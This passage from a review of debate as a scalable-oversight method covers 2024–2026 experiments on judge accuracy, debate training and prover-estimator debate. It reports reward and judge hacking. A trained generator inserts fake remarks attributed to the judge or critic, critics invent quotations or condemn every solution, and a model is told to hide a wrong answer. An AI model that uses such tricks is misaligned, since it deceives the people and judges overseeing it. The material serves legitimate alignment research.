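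Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. By itself it scored 69.8% after debates, about the same as people. When they told it to adopt the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters knew which profile it had, it scored 78.5%. This is surprising, because the profiles included the sceptics' beliefs.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks with no hidden text. A strong model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning with grids. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Neither side had to defend a position it did not hold. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the strong model defended its solution without a critic.

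Accuracy overrates a judge who approves everything. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, that judge is right 80% of the time but never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", let *P* be the share of solutions given that verdict that deserve it, and *R* the share of solutions deserving it that receive it. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge who approves everything gets 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", or about 0.44 overall.

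Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, although one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs. In the successful pairs, the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic did not have this advantage, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

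Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more because they always held or failed together. The results do cast doubt on the value of a long exchange, since the critic's first message produced the whole gain and further rounds rarely changed a verdict. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was mostly relying on the critic's ability. Such a judge might do much worse with a critic that was trying to mislead it, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this.

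*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about. For one question, the judge had to decide whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely funded research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Most judges did not know the facts, though no text was hidden from them.

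In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. Among 80 people in consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. But the debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, and their final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. Two further groups read debates before discussing the question with other people or with models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points between reading the debates and starting those discussions, and neither gain was statistically significant. The average improvement across the three debate groups was about 10 points.

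The researchers also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their verdicts. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues gave models general beliefs to adopt, some of them false, the judges finished close to human accuracy but did not reproduce the advantage Rahman and colleagues had found.

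### When a debate helps

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Much of the evidence fits this, since the gains are large when the judge can't read the story and small or absent when the judge can look up the answer or already knows it. The successful pairs in Elasky and colleagues' experiment also fit, if information includes analysis. The judges in those pairs could see the whole program, but the critics were better at finding what was wrong with it.

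The judge also has to be able to use what the debaters supply. Gemma 7B and Gemma-3-4B had plenty to learn from stronger models and still did worse after debates. The people in Carro and colleagues' study knew less about the questions than most of the model judges, yet they improved. Debate seems to help much more when judges don't know the subject than when they are weak at evaluating arguments.

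Checkable evidence probably matters too. Human judges reached 88% accuracy when software verified the debaters' quotations, but 57.6% on the technology questions, where the debaters had no shared text to quote. The tasks differ too much for a clean comparison. But in the supersonic debate, the dishonest side asserted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde could not check that claim.

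### Why beating consultancy is a weaker result

In every study that compared debate with ordinary consultancy, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant may be right far more often, as Gemini was when it chose its own answers. Consultancy also gives the judge only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of refutation by testing double consultancy, in which each answer has its own consultant but the consultants don't respond to each other. On easier questions, judges scored 73.5% with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions, they scored 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's lead over single consultancy on the easier questions and more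 than half of it on the harder ones, so refutation could explain only the remaining 0.3 and 3.7 percentage points.

A method can also outperform consultancy and still leave the judge wrong much of the time. Judges' overall accuracy did not exceed 90%, OpenAI's earlier target, in any of the human studies. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 94% on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, but accuracy at the same confidence threshold was only 74% in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Setting aside uncertain verdicts works only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and the questions set aside still lack reliable oversight.

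None of these experiments directly tested obfuscated arguments. In a reading test, for example, the honest debater can search the whole story for a passage that exposes the lie. Most of the experiments also measured average accuracy with debaters that had not been trained against the judge. A model whose reward depends on the verdict can learn which false arguments win, even if the judge rarely makes mistakes.

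## Training models by debate and repairing the protocol, 2023 to 2026

Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes the judge's rare mistakes matter more. The model may seldom produce a bad argument that fools the judge, but each time it does, the reward makes the model more likely to use that argument again.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Irving compared this to training a Go program against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, an amateur player, said his own game gets worse when he faces too many weak opponents.

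In reward hacking, a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in how it is scored instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is the form that exploits a judge's errors. It is a particular danger in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where another model acts as judge and supplies the rewards. Training also changes what counts as success, mainly to whether a model's opening answers become more accurate, because users will normally see those answers without any debate.

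The first attempts used QuALITY, the reading test. Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic drafted a research agenda, shared with New York University, in which two debaters, usually copies of one model, argue over a question with two possible answers. Bowman described a version with a human judge in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. When Anthropic published a progress update by Ansh Radhakrishnan in autumn 2023, training the debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first significant improvement from training a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Both projects assigned the debaters their answers, wrong ones half the time, so the models learned to argue for a given answer rather than to choose a correct one.

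### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model that chooses its own answer. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. A generator, Alice, writes a solution, and a critic, Bob, writes a short critique of it. A judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.

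The researchers sampled eight verdicts from the judge for each debate. Alice received the share of verdicts in her favour, *r*, and Bob received 1 − *r*, so six verdicts out of eight for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed during training. It could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

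For comparison, the team ran ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge sees only Alice's solution. They also trained a model on the true answers, which gave a rough upper limit. In the other runs, they used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

Under ordinary RLAIF, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With debate it peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and the upper limit:

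(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

The gain at the peak is only about 2 percentage points and is based on four debate runs, three RLAIF runs and one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. Developers without the true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training at that point.

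To track how well the judge was doing, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. Let *FP* be the number of wrong solutions it accepts and *TN* the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

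Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct ones and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.73. If Alice learns to make wrong solutions more convincing, the judge might accept 74 correct and 23 wrong ones. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.97, but the MCC falls to 0.17. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily under ordinary RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

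### What the models learned to do

Without a critic, Alice learned to write remarks into her solutions as if they came from the judge or from Bob. She did this in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%. She also wrote with unjustified authority or declared a problem flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

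In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next, which leaves one order for each subset of letters 1 to 7, or 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may arrive later, or the secretary may have typed it already. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704 over all the subsets. Alice's solution included the comment "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part, and the judge accepted 128.

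With a real critic, Alice did not develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts. Bob often won by pointing out steps she had skipped or not justified. In one debate, Alice calculated the minimum of an expression at a value it could not take. Bob explained this within a 100-word limit, and the judge rejected her answer. Bob also quibbled about wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex, but this rarely won him a majority of votes.

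The standard prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because he received a higher reward when Alice lost. A prompt that told him instead to present the strongest case against her led to the same behaviour, so the reward mattered more than the instructions.

The word limit was essential. In preliminary runs without one, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. The main runs therefore limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way like this. But the limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

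The team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, her accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies, though, were full of capital letters and accusations.

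In another test, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So a model may recognise an error and still struggle to convince a weaker judge, whose verdicts may change too rarely or too inconsistently for the model to learn from.

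Judge hacking also seems to spread easily from one problem to others. It set in sooner when the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, so a trick learned on a few will work on many others, while mathematical skills are more specific. This supports Yudkowsky's 2021 warning that a strong search for high ratings will find the errors in the ratings. Debate slowed that process on these tasks, but on questions of value or taste, which have no checkable answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

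The experiment is also relevant to Ngo's doubt that debate could remove unsafe traits a system already has. The team told Alice to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes gave herself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After further training she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both with and without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is probably much easier to override than a goal a model learned in earlier training.

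### Does the critic need training?

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. Their generator also became more accurate, but their critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution seemed correct and then attacked it in the final message, when the generator could no longer answer.

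Accuracy can improve even when the verdicts are this bad. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, the generator still earns more by being correct. But a user would learn little from such a judge about whether a particular answer is correct, and if the critic began to win every time, the generator would have nothing left to learn from. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Wells and colleagues had to limit the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

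Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged the results. If *J*(*a*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *a* after critique *c*, the ideal generator picks the solution with the highest score against its most damaging critique:

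max over *a* of min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*).

The researchers approximated this by choosing the best of a limited number of samples for each player. They could then strengthen one player without changing the other, which is difficult in real training.

On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest yielded solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no clear difference, so a critic given only instructions seemed to be enough.

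Google DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest the opposite. When the critic was a frozen model, training did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment chose the best of 10 or 20 samples, which is a weak form of optimisation, whereas a long training run gives the generator time to discover what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also optimised each question separately, so its method could not reveal a trick that works on every question, such as Alice inventing remarks from the judge. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

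### Prover-estimator debate

Trained critics and rebuttals help when a debater can see what is wrong with an argument, but not with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can locate the error. The training experiments hardly test this problem because their debates are short. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours.

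In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which changes the second debater's task. The prover, again called Alice, supports her main claim with several subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and they continue until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge.

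Bob no longer needs to find the error. Suppose Alice's argument works only if all of its 100 steps are true, and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so Bob has cast serious doubt on it without identifying a false step. Alice can pick a step at random and say that 99% is too low. She is right by 1 percentage point in 99 cases out of 100, and wrong by 99 points in the other. If the stakes are proportional to the size of the error, her expected gain is zero.

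Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that when Alice lies, Bob can produce estimates she can't distinguish from the truth, using only about as much computing power as she has. Her expected reward is then close to zero. In earlier forms of debate, an honest debater might have needed exponentially more computing power than a dishonest one.

The same arithmetic can defeat an honest prover. If all 100 steps are true, Bob can still put each at 99%, which lowers the probability of the whole argument to 37%, and Alice can only show that he is off by 1 point on any one step. The proof that honesty wins therefore requires stability: small errors in the estimates for the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. An argument based on 100 independent pieces of evidence is stable if any 51 of them are enough. Bob would have to lower his estimates to around 50% to make the conclusion doubtful,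 and Alice could easily expose errors that large.

The rewards also grow by a fixed factor each round, so that Alice gains more from exposing a false estimate than she lost in all the earlier rounds. If an argument can tolerate errors only up to ε, this factor must be at least 1/ε. If the limit is 1 percentage point, each round must count at least 100 times as much as the one before. If an argument isn't stable, a prover still doesn't gain by lying, but an honest prover may be unable to win.

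Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. For her, the problem had always been how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post. Supporters thought the result should matter to anyone who had expected obfuscation to make lying a winning strategy. The designers agreed they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. Independent evidence can make an argument stable, but the judge then has to know that the evidence is independent.

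A judge with a consistent bias creates another problem. Suppose people tend to underrate the probability of any claim that sounds negative. Alice can choose subclaims that trigger this bias, and Bob will lose if he gives their true probabilities. If he instead predicts the judge's mistaken probabilities, Alice can choose subclaims whose mistaken probabilities contradict each other.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models and trained them by reinforcement learning on long texts with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

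The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, had meanwhile tried to work out what a developer would need besides debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) outlined a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It also requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees about exploration. Exploration matters because a model can't learn a winning honest strategy that it never tries. Hilton and colleagues conclude that if all these requirements were met, debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a model a training objective that matches what people want.

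Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He thought that other forms of scalable oversight, including amplification, would probably run into the same problem once models became too capable for people to supervise reliably. That August he debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, and they discussed scalable oversight at length. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of the event, Yudkowsky suggests that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signals strong disagreement.
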